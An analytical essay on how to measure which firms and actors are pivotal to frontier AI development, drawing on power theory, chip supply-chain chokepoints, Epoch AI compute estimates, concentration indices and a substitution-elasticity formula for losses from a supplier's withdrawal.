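# How to measure which actors hold pivotal power over frontier AI development

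## What it means for an actor to be pivotal

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. No company does that work alone. Developers such as OpenAI need compute, the computing capacity used to research, train and run AI models. Compute comes from data centres full of specialised chips, which are made through a long supply chain where a few firms dominate several steps. An actor anywhere in this system is pivotal if it can change a stated outcome within a stated time by changing its own conduct. Measuring pivotal power means finding out which actors can do this, for which outcomes, and how much they can change them.

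Size is a poor guide to whether an actor is pivotal. The Japanese company Nittobo makes T-glass, a glass-fibre cloth that keeps large chip packages flat when they heat up. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* puts its share of world supply at roughly 90 percent, yet its electronic materials segment had sales of only about $266 million in 2025, which is tiny by the standards of the AI industry. Rivals in Taiwan and China have tried to make comparable cloth, but too little of their output is good enough to sell. Nittobo's new capacity at Fukushima will not reach the market before mid-2027. *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026) reports that shortages persist even though the company plans to reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029. *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡* (2026),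 in the business magazine Toyo Keizai, reports that Japanese makers of circuit-board laminate were still blaming glass cloth for slow sales in August 2026, nearly three years into the shortage.

The three largest cloud companies take in a combined 63 percent of cloud infrastructure revenue, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, who treats that share as a rough measure of the capacity they own. If one of them gave up frontier AI, it could sell or lease its chips to somebody else, and its customers could try the other two. Some training runs would slip, perhaps by months. Nittobo's customers, by contrast, would have almost nowhere to go if it stopped weaving. A firm can therefore own a good deal of the world's compute and still change little by leaving.

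Such a cheap input matters so much because losing it does far more harm than a rise in its price. Akimitsu uses the standard result that a 1 percent rise in an input's price raises the product's unit cost by θ percent, where θ is the input's share of that cost. If the input makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about a tenth of a percent, which the buyer barely notices. But if the buyer can't get the input, the chip can't be made. A small supplier's revenue therefore doesn't show how much damage losing its supply would do.

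### The supply chain, step by step

The table covers an AI chip's path from the machines that print its circuits to the developer who trains a model on it. The last column shows figures Akimitsu compiled as of July 2026.

| Step | What it makes | Example firm | Leading share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Scanners that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light | ASML | 100% (ASML) |
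| Foundry | Processors, from a designer's plans | TSMC | 92% (Taiwan, leading-edge logic) |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor | SK hynix | about 57% (top firm) |
| Advanced packaging | One AI chip out of processor and memory; TSMC's version is called CoWoS | TSMC | 90% (TSMC) |
| Chip design | The plans for the chip, and the software that runs on it | Nvidia | 86% (top firm, AI chips) |
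| Cloud | Data centres that rent out computing capacity | Amazon | 63% (top three) |
| Developer | The AI models themselves | OpenAI | 19% (top firm, by usage on one platform) |

In practice, the chip designer comes first and hires most of the other firms. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), Nvidia's annual report names TSMC and Samsung as its foundries, all three large memory makers as suppliers, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors. It does not list Nittobo, which sells cloth to laminate makers several steps away from Nvidia and until recently had no reason to talk to Nvidia. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites OECD analysis showing that market shares for a whole sector can understate its dependence on particular inputs that are hard to replace. A chokepoint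 is a step that few suppliers control and for which buyers can't find a replacement in the time that matters.

Sastry and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues summarise the reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Compute is detectable because frontier training takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and nobody can buy or run that many inconspicuously. It is excludable because a seller can withhold a physical object, which is much harder to do with an algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and calculate how many operations per second they perform. The narrow supply chain makes detection and exclusion easier still.

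Heim and colleagues acknowledge the argument's limits. Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, and some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took fewer than 10²³ operations, around a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Even where the argument holds, it only makes it plausible that somebody in the chain could change the course of frontier AI. We need a definition of power to work out who that is.

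### Power over others and power to bring something about

*The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, is the usual starting point. Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something "that B would not otherwise do". A man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all comply, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left at a junction where most cars go straight on does have power.

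Dahl turned this into a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way when A acts, and p₂ the probability that B responds in that way when A does not act. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

In his example, the Senate votes to raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals to the nation on television, and with probability 0.1 if he doesn't. The difference, 0.3, is the president's power over the Senate on taxes through a televised appeal.

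Dahl distinguished M, his measure of an actor's power, from the base of that power, which is the inert resources the actor can exploit. Comparing two actors' bases is useful only to the extent that it helps the analyst infer how others will respond to those actors. A stock of AI chips is a base, so ranking companies by compute ranks their bases.

An actor can have far more resources than another without having more power. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, describes a committee of three members who cast 50, 49 and 1 votes and decide by majority. The member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with 1, because each can win only by joining the member with 50.

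Riker's larger complaint was that political scientists used one word for two things, power over people and power over outcomes. He imagined three people who each have an equal chance of settling an outcome and no way of influencing one another. By Dahl's formula, each has zero power over each of the others. By the voting index of Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, which counts how often a voter is the one who turns a losing side into a winning one, each has a third of the power. Keith Dowding later gave the two ideas names, which Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, report in the course of criticising him: "outcome power" is the ability to bring about outcomes or help to, and "social power" is the ability to change other people's incentives deliberately. (Luck, in this literature, means getting what one wants without trying.)

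"Pivotal" refers to power over an outcome. Theorists still disagree about how separate this is from power over other actors. Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* (2023) holds that an agent's power is essentially a relation between the agent and an outcome, and that some social power is not power over anybody. Pansardi's *Power to and power over* (2012) treats the two as aspects of a single concept. For supply chains, it seems safe to leave this unsettled, since an analyst can fix the outcome first, ask who could change it, and only then ask whom that actor has power over.

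Being pivotal often gives an actor power over others. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) models how this works between states. The target of a threat gives in only if doing so would hurt it less than the threatened loss, so that loss limits what anyone can demand. Withholding an input inflicts little loss on a target that can buy or build a close substitute. In the paper's example, the threat to keep ASML's machines from China works only as long as China cannot acquire or make machines nearly as good. Targets also anticipate threats and move production home, which weakens that power before anyone uses it.

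An actor can also be influential without being pivotal. If a motion passes by 60 votes to 40, each of the 60 voters helped to pass it, but none could have defeated it alone. Abizadeh (2025) defends the general claim that someone can play a causal role in an outcome without making a difference to it. Frontier AI presumably has many such actors. For example, a developer might publish a training method that every competitor adopts, when two of them were weeks away from finding it themselves. That developer would be influential, even though the field would look much the same without it.

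### Four choices behind every test

Dahl doubted that anyone could rank actors by power in general. He could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought nobody could say who had more power until somebody decided what made the two cases comparable. He and two colleagues had also ranked 34 US senators by their apparent influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. Senator Magnuson ranked near the top on foreign policy and near the bottom on taxes.

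A test of pivotal power over frontier AI runs into the same trouble, and whoever designs one has to make four choices.

Judging whether an actor is pivotal starts with specifying an outcome definite enough for an observer to check later. Examples include a particular training run taking place, a model with a certain capability existing by the end of 2027, or a pause on training lasting a year.

The next element is the act, which might be supplying something, withholding it, or starting or stopping an activity. These acts can have very different effects, even when the same firm does them. Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026* reports that Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, has at least 95 percent of the market for the insulating film in the substrates under AI chips. In 2026 the company raised the film's price by about 30 percent. It also reportedly told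 customers in mainland China that it would cut their deliveries by 30 percent, though Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* calls that figure unconfirmed. Film accounts for about 30 percent of a substrate's materials cost, so the price rise adds roughly 9 percent to that cost (0.3 × 0.3) and a smaller percentage to the cost of a finished chip. The cut, if it is real, leaves some Chinese manufacturers without film, and China is thought to make less than 5 percent of the film it needs.

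Whether an actor is pivotal also depends on how much time others have to find a substitute. Three Chinese films are going through qualification, and the maker of the most advanced one plans to double its capacity at the end of 2026. Ajinomoto could well be pivotal for Chinese chip packaging over six months but not over five years.

Finally, the baseline, p₂ in Dahl's formula, is what would have happened if the actor had not changed its conduct. It is easy to leave unstated, but the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. If Nittobo shut down, an analyst could measure the loss against the company's fiscal 2025 capacity or the capacity it plans for fiscal 2029, and the second loss is 3.6 times the first. The analyst also has to decide how everyone else responds to the act, since the gap will be much smaller if rivals rush to fill it than if they do nothing.

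Which actors are pivotal can depend heavily on the outcome chosen, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer plans to start a large training run next month on chips already installed in one cloud company's data centre, and no other site will have room for the run for a year. The act is withdrawal, the time allowed is a year, and in the baseline everyone carries on as planned. If the outcome is that this run takes place, the developer and the cloud company are each pivotal, but Nittobo is not, because the chips already exist. If the outcome is instead that the world's factories deliver the number of AI chips they have planned for the year, with everything else unchanged, Nittobo becomes pivotal. The developer no longer is, because other buyers would take its place in the queue.

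Identifying pivotal actors matters for catastrophic risk because it determines whom a safety agreement must include. A pause on training needs every developer who could break it alone by starting a run, but verifying the pause requires other members, such as chip suppliers. The notes to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggest monitoring EUV machines, HBM production, processor fabrication and the later production steps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) bases its plan for tracking every new chip on the same handful of suppliers. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to keep the supply chain concentrated, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that Chinese investment in chipmaking may end the concentration whatever governments prefer. Concentration also creates risks. When nobody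 can replace a supplier, an accident at its plant affects everyone downstream; Akimitsu cites research on how disruption from the 2011 earthquake in Japan spread through supplier links and caused a sizeable loss to the wider economy. Deliberate misuse would affect just as many people, and Heim and colleagues warn that regulators, governments and companies could all abuse central control over compute.

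## Who holds the compute, and what shares can show

Rankings of AI companies usually start with compute, because it is easier for outsiders to count than talent or ideas. Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. It publishes separate estimates of the chips that suppliers have sold, companies own and developers use, because the company that owns a chip is often not the one that runs models on it. At Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana, Amazon has about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic is probably the only company using them. Those chips count towards Amazon's total in the ownership estimates and Anthropic's in the use estimates.

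The unit throughout is the H100-equivalent. To convert a chip, Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Trainium2 as about 0.66. The conversion leaves out memory and software, so Epoch treats it as approximate and trusts it most for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck.

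### Chips sold

Nvidia rarely discloses how many chips it has sold, so Epoch estimates the number from the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing hardware. Epoch splits that revenue among chip models, using executives' comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. For 2025 it assumes $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200.

Outsiders can check this against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells (the next generation) outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. That is decent agreement for an outside estimate, but each missing Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The model's net shortfall is therefore roughly 0.85 million H100-equivalents, which is more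 than SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, was using at the end of the year.

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Epoch infers Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its revenue, and the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts plus Broadcom's margin. It relies mainly on Amazon's disclosure for Amazon's chips, and on outside analysts for Huawei's.

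Suppliers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these, about two-thirds, to Nvidia and about 3.7 million, almost a fifth, to Google's TPUs. Akimitsu gives Nvidia a higher share, 86 percent of AI chips. This may be partly because Google kept its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers, so a count of chips on open sale would miss them.

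TPU output has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's Josh You and Venkat Somala estimate that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to over half of Google's TPU stock nine months earlier. Google's share of supply may not have risen as fast, because Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions from all suppliers are growing about 2.5-fold a year.

### Chips owned

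Nvidia told investors that the five largest cloud companies, the hyperscalers, accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, but it gave no figures for individual companies. Epoch AI divides the total using estimates from analysts such as Omdia, which estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

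Capital spending data helps catch mistakes in estimates of who buys Nvidia's chips. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending just as AI was driving that spending up. Epoch found this implausible and raised the estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent.

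A hyperscaler's share of Nvidia's revenue also understates its share of the chips, because big customers pay less. Suppose hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d. They pay (1 − d) of the full price, while the average buyer pays (1 − hd). Each dollar they spend therefore buys

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at one half and d between 5 and 10 percent, Epoch has to raise their chip counts by 3 to 6 percent.

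Epoch uses different evidence for other owners. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, reports the power capacity of its data centres, which reached 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this into about 781,000 H100-equivalents. For China, Epoch adds Huawei's chips to the Nvidia and AMD chips that went to Chinese customers through official channels.

Google owns the most AI compute, around 5 million H100-equivalents or about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the compute that Epoch tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024. (Epoch's newsletter announcing the finding gives about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent.) Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch separately estimates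 that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. At the top of that range, China's share would be about 13 percent.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold affects every owner's estimate in the same direction. Two companies' ranges can therefore overlap even when one very likely has more compute than the other.

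### Chips used

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use. The figures below are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch's estimates of use cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

| Developer | Median, million H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
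|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips times an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Chip counts at two known sites |

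OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this power into a number of chips using the power draw of each type of server, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Epoch gives 90 percent odds that the gigawatts cover only computing equipment and 10 percent that they cover the whole facility, including cooling, which would mean fewer chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million chips, close to the power-based estimate.

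Anthropic's figure is less certain. It rests on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, it may pay less per chip, or its rival's estimate may be wrong. The Indiana campus offers some support for the estimate, since it alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents and Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere.

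For Google DeepMind, Epoch starts from the 3.42 million H100-equivalents it thinks Google had up and running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch then assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half, mostly through businesses that use its Gemini models, and 57 percent of the rest:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

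The full simulation gives 1.58 million. Google did not provide the 35 and 57 percent figures, and Epoch says choosing them took significant guesswork. The same problem arises for Meta's lab, because Meta also needs chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch estimates that the lab has between a third and four-fifths of the company's compute, and calls this range "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

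SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its compute is in two data centres near Memphis whose chip counts are fairly well known. Even so, its median is 635,000 in the documentation and 615,000 in the announcement.

The intervals allow only a loose ranking. OpenAI almost certainly had more compute than Anthropic, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Nobody outside OpenAI and DeepMind can say which of the two had more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only developers based in the United States, so Chinese developers are missing.

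Total compute use is also only a rough guide to how much compute goes into building the next model. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, or roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents, went to research and training, and the other half served its customers. Epoch finds weak evidence, mainly from Alphabet's spending on shared AI research, that DeepMind had around 1 million H100-equivalents for research and training. DeepMind could therefore have had less total compute than OpenAI but more for research and training, which matter most for the frontier.

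These estimates went out of date quickly. Epoch updated its sales data in November 2026, but its estimates of use stop at December 2025. Anthropic has been catching up since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Use can also shift without anyone buying more chips. In May 2026 SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent, agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what SpaceXAI had been using in December.

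### Measuring concentration

Economists usually boil a list of shares down to one number with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. It ranges from close to zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 (100²) for a monopoly. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

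If the five developers in the table are the whole market, their shares are 28.4, 25.8, 19.4, 16.3 and 10.0 percent. The squares of the unrounded shares are about 809, 668, 377, 264 and 101, which add up to roughly 2,220. That is above the threshold in the guidelines, but it mostly reflects the decision to count only five firms, since five equal firms would score 2,000.

The index also changes little when developers change rank, so it barely helps an analyst identify which developer is pivotal. With DeepMind at its median, 1.58 million, it ranks second and the index is 2,219. At the bottom of its interval, 1.01 million, DeepMind drops to third and the index is still 2,219. At the top of the interval, DeepMind is well ahead of everyone else, but the index rises only to about 2,450.

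A bigger difficulty is that frontier developers probably hold less than half of all AI compute. The rest runs recommendation systems, image and video generators, smaller developers' models and much else. Epoch doesn't know exactly how much of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 was operating. The total is about 16 million if chips take one quarter to go from delivery to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. The next table divides the same five medians by each possible total.

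| Total compute counted | OpenAI's share | Share of all five | The five's contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers only (6.1 million) | 28% | 100% | 2,220 |
| Operating chips, two-quarter lag (12 million) | 15% | 51% | 580 |
| Operating chips, one-quarter lag (16 million) | 11% | 38% | 325 |
| All chips sold (20 million) | 9% | 31% | 210 |

Counting the users outside the five would raise the last three scores, but not to the level of the first. With the total of 16 million, the index would be below 800 even if everyone else's compute were split among users as large as Anthropic. The same five companies with the same chips can therefore look like a tight oligopoly or like modest participants in a fragmented market, depending on the total used.

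The right total for calculating shares of compute depends on the outcome in question and on how easily owners can switch chips to other uses. For a training run that must start next month, chips that serve advertisements in another company's data centre hardly matter. Over two years, their owner could assign them to an AI lab or rent them to one, so leaving them out would overstate the current leaders' share.

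Shares of worldwide compute are more concentrated among owners than among users, and most concentrated among suppliers. Google owns 25 percent and four other hyperscalers together own 46 percent, which gives ownership a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 1,150. The index for supply is over 4,500, nearly all of it from Nvidia's two-thirds share. This is some reason to look for pivotal actors among chip suppliers before developers. The evidence is weak, though, because an index based on chip counts leaves out companies such as Nittobo, which makes glass cloth.

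### What Hirschman was measuring

The index began as a tool for studying power between countries. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced a version of it in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He wanted to know how Germany had gained influence over the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe in the 1930s by drawing in their trade. A country that sold a large part of its exports to Germany could not quickly find other buyers, so it had to take seriously any hint that Germany might stop buying. Germany had far less to lose, because each of these countries was a minor trading partner.

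Hirschman therefore calculated his index separately for each country, taking the shares of its trade that went to each partner and finding the square root of the sum of their squares. Orris Herfindahl left out the square root when he used the measure in 1950 to study the American steel industry. Economists now apply his version to whole markets, where it no longer shows who depends on whom.

Hirschman's original approach also works for AI chips. Epoch estimates that Trainium2 made up about 52 percent of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by electrical power, and that the rest was Nvidia chips and TPUs. Anthropic's index across chip designers is therefore between about 3,860, if Nvidia and Google split the remainder evenly, and about 5,010, if one of them supplied all of it. OpenAI relied almost entirely on Nvidia chips that year and would score close to 10,000. A threat from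 Nvidia would presumably have worried OpenAI much more than Anthropic, a difference that Nvidia's share of the world market doesn't reveal.

Even this version leaves out how quickly customers could switch suppliers, because shares record only past purchases. Pivotal power depends on that ability to switch. In Hirschman's account, Germany had a hold over its neighbours because they could not redirect their trade in time. Similarly, two customers with identical scores can be in very different positions if one could switch suppliers in a month and the other would need three years to rewrite its software.

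An actor's size can be a poor guide to its power even when nobody needs time to adjust. In Riker's committee, the members with 49 votes and 1 vote are equally powerful, but they would add 2,401 and 1 to the index, respectively.

### From resources to power

If shares of a single resource show so little, an analyst might combine many kinds of evidence. *AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim et al., 2025) proposes a composite measure of how much power different actors have to shape AI. It breaks power down much as Dahl did. The bases of an actor's power are resources such as compute or money. The actor's means are the ways it uses them, such as refusing to sell or lobbying a government. Scope covers the matters on which the actor can change what others do, and degree is how large that change can be.

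A cloud company's base might be a million chips, and its means might be refusing to renew a customer's lease. The scope would then be that customer's training plans, and the degree might be a four-month delay. Epoch's data cover only the base.

The proposal calls for a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts works towards a collective judgement. Each expert answers the same questions separately, sees a summary of the others' answers, and can then revise. This repeats over several rounds, usually anonymously so that nobody defers to the most senior member. The method seems sensible for assessing things that nobody can count, such as lobbying. But so far Kim and colleagues have published only a design, with no scores, so nobody can check whether the index would pick out the right actors.

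A composite score based on expert ratings might not identify the pivotal actors. Experts can only rate actors they have thought about, and few people in AI had heard of Nittobo before the shortage. The score also depends on how its parts are weighted. Suppose a cloud company scores 9 out of 10 on bases and 2 on degree, while a small supplier scores 2 and 9. They tie with equal weights, and a slight change in the weights puts either one ahead. But a supplier with few resources that can stop production for a year is pivotal for that year's output, whatever its average score. The breakdown into bases, means, scope and degree is probably more useful as a set of questions about each actor than as parts of a single score.

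The political scientist David Baldwin gave a more general warning in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). He argued that nobody can say what counts as a power resource without first specifying who is trying to get whom to do what. For example, aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs may be worse than useless in a crisis that calls for conventional ones. Baldwin thought that analysts who ignored this kept running into what they called the paradox of unrealised power, in which a country with enormous resources loses to a much weaker one. His explanation was that they had often counted resources that were of little use in that contest, whereas the analysts themselves tended to blame the stronger country's lack of skill or will.

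Compute is more flexible than a bomber. The same chips can train a model, serve customers or be rented out, and SpaceX's deal with Anthropic shows that an owner can switch between these uses within months. This makes compute more like money, which Baldwin accepted was unusually easy to convert from one use to another, so shares of compute deserve more attention than most counts of resources. Shares can also settle simple questions about capacity. Epoch estimates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. So by the end of 2025, no single developer could have prevented a run of that size by withdrawing, and the gap between OpenAI's share and Anthropic's made no difference to this.

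Which part of Google's compute matters depends on the contest. By Epoch's median estimates, Google was operating 3.42 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with about 1.58 million for DeepMind, 1.1 million for other users of its cloud and 0.74 million for the rest of its business. If Google wanted to build a larger model than its rivals, it could give DeepMind some of the 0.74 million, leaving less for products such as search and advertising. If it wanted to put pressure on a developer that rents from it, its leverage would depend mainly on how much of the 1.1 million that developer was using and how soon the developer could find the same capacity elsewhere.

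## Testing one actor at a time: what is lost if it withdraws

A removal test compares an outcome when an actor takes part with the outcome after the actor withdraws and others have adjusted. The difference is what is lost if the actor withdraws. The test applies Dahl's subtraction to an industry. At least one of the two outcomes never happens, so the analyst has to estimate it, and most of the work is estimating how everyone else would respond.

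The analyst removes the actor from the baseline. The result depends heavily on what leaves with it. A cloud company's chips stay in use if it leases its data centres to a competitor, but not if a court orders it to switch them off. Other firms then adjust by running down stocks, using spare capacity, switching to an inferior substitute or building new plants, roughly in that order. These adjustments take anything from days to years, so the analyst repeats the comparison with the baseline for several lengths of time.

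Suppose one supplier makes 60 of the 100 chips an industry produces each month. When it withdraws, its rivals can immediately make 10 more a month, and from the seventh month new production lines raise their monthly output by another 5 each month. The industry makes 50 chips in the first month, 80 in the twelfth and 100 again in the sixteenth. The replacement time, meaning how long others need to restore what the withdrawn actor supplied, is 16 months. By then the industry has made 525 fewer chips than it otherwise would have, which is more than five months of normal output.

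That calculation assumes output would otherwise have stayed at 100. If output would have grown by 3 chips a month, it would have reached 148 by month 16, and the rivals would not catch up until month 40. The supply of AI chips has been growing much faster than that. An analyst who measures recovery against last year's output could therefore badly underestimate a supplier's power.

### A formula for the loss

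Economists often use one number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), to summarize how easily a buyer can replace one input with another. If the price of one input rises 1 percent relative to another, the buyer purchases about σ percent less of it relative to the other, so a high σ means that replacement is easy.

Clayton and colleagues use σ to work out how much a country loses when a foreign power withholds some of its imports. In the simplest case, a buyer divides its budget equally among n inputs that are equally useful and equally expensive. Because the inputs are imperfect substitutes, a mixture is worth more than the same quantity of any one of them. In the standard production function with a constant σ, the value of the mixture that a fixed budget buys is proportional to n^(1/(σ−1)). When σ is 3, this is √n, so a buyer that loses five of its ten inputs and spends its whole budget on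 the other five gets √0.5, or 71 percent, of the value it got before.

When inputs differ in price or usefulness, shares of spending take the place of the count. Let Ω be the share of the buyer's spending that went to the inputs it has lost. What the budget buys then shrinks to (1 − Ω)^(1/(σ−1)) of its former value. One more parameter, β, covers returns to scale: when the buyer has 1 percent more of every input, its output rises by β percent. In logarithms, the result is

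loss = β/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω))

As a percentage, output falls by 1 − e^(−loss). Clayton and colleagues keep β below 1, but setting it to 1 simplifies the arithmetic because output then falls in proportion to the value of the inputs. The table gives the fall in output for three values of σ.

| Share of spending cut off (Ω) | σ = 1.5 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 29% | 13% |
| 90% | 99% | 68% | 37% |
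| 99% | 99.99% | 90% | 60% |

The loss from a supplier's withdrawal rises steeply as its share of the buyer's spending nears 100 percent, because the loss depends on the share that goes to other suppliers. When the supplier's share rises from 90 to 99 percent, the others' share falls by nine-tenths. In logarithms, this adds as much to the loss as the supplier's rise from zero to 90 percent did. With σ at 3, the rise from 90 to 99 percent increases the lost output by 22 percentage points, compared with only 7 for a rise from 50 to 59 percent.

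This steepness helps explain why the United States relies so heavily on financial sanctions. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) estimates that the United States and its allies supply more than 80 or 90 percent of the financial services that many countries buy from abroad. Financial services are also hard to replace, with a σ of about 1.78, compared with 6 for other goods and services. If a coalition that supplied 90 percent of a country's foreign purchases withdrew, the effective price of what was left would rise about 19-fold for finance but only about 58 percent for the rest. Finance therefore gives the American coalition much of its power, even though most countries spend little on it.

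Near-total control isn't always necessary, though. When σ is 1.5, a buyer that loses half of its inputs already loses three-quarters of its output, so it has little left to lose. With β at 1, each further point of control does more damage than the last only if σ is above 2. Below 2, a supplier with a modest share can do most of the damage that a monopolist could.

### When a cheap part stops production

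As σ falls towards 1, even an input that accounts for a tiny share of spending becomes important. With σ at 1.01 and β at 1, losing an input that accounts for 1 percent of spending cuts output by 63 percent. At σ = 1 or below, the formula no longer applies, because the buyer needs every input to produce anything. An input's share of spending then makes no difference, so a lack of cheap glass cloth can stop production just as a lack of processors can. An expensive input with close substitutes can matter much less. At σ = 6, losing inputs that account for half of spending cuts output by 13 percent.

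A single σ is too crude for an AI chip, however. Extra memory can't make up for missing glass cloth, so σ is close to zero between different kinds of part, though it may be very high between two makers of the same part. Economists handle this by nesting one production function inside another. Clayton and colleagues (2026), for example, separate finance from everything else, then one industry from another, then domestic from foreign products, and then one foreign country from another, with a different σ at each level.

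Nesting shows where to look for a pivotal supplier. Nittobo's importance depends on how much adequate cloth the other weavers could deliver, because any shortfall in cloth limits the output of finished chips. An analyst who grouped cloth with all other electronic materials would get a small Ω and a high σ, and would miss the problem. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their estimates, where China's share of a country's imported goods may look moderate even if China controls nearly all of the rare earths that chipmaking needs.

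### From countries to firms

Applying the formula to an AI company requires several extra assumptions, starting with the budget. Clayton and colleagues assume that a country spends what it earns, so its spending stays the same after a cutoff. A company that maximises profit would cut back, because each dollar spent on inputs now produces less. For such a company, Clayton and colleagues replace β with β/(1 − β). If β = 0.8 (the value they use in their estimates), σ = 3 and half of all inputs are cut off, the country's output falls by 24 percent, but the company's profit falls by 75 percent. A developer that is spending investors' money to stay at the frontier is presumably closer to the fixed-budget case, at least while investors keep funding it.

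The formula also assumes the buyer can get as much as it wants from the remaining suppliers at the old price. That is reasonable if Nvidia stops selling to one small developer, which can rent other chips without noticeably affecting their price or supply. If Nvidia stopped selling to everybody, all of its customers would want Google's TPUs at once, and Google could not make enough. The formula would then greatly understate the loss, and the analyst would need to know how much output each remaining supplier could add and how soon.

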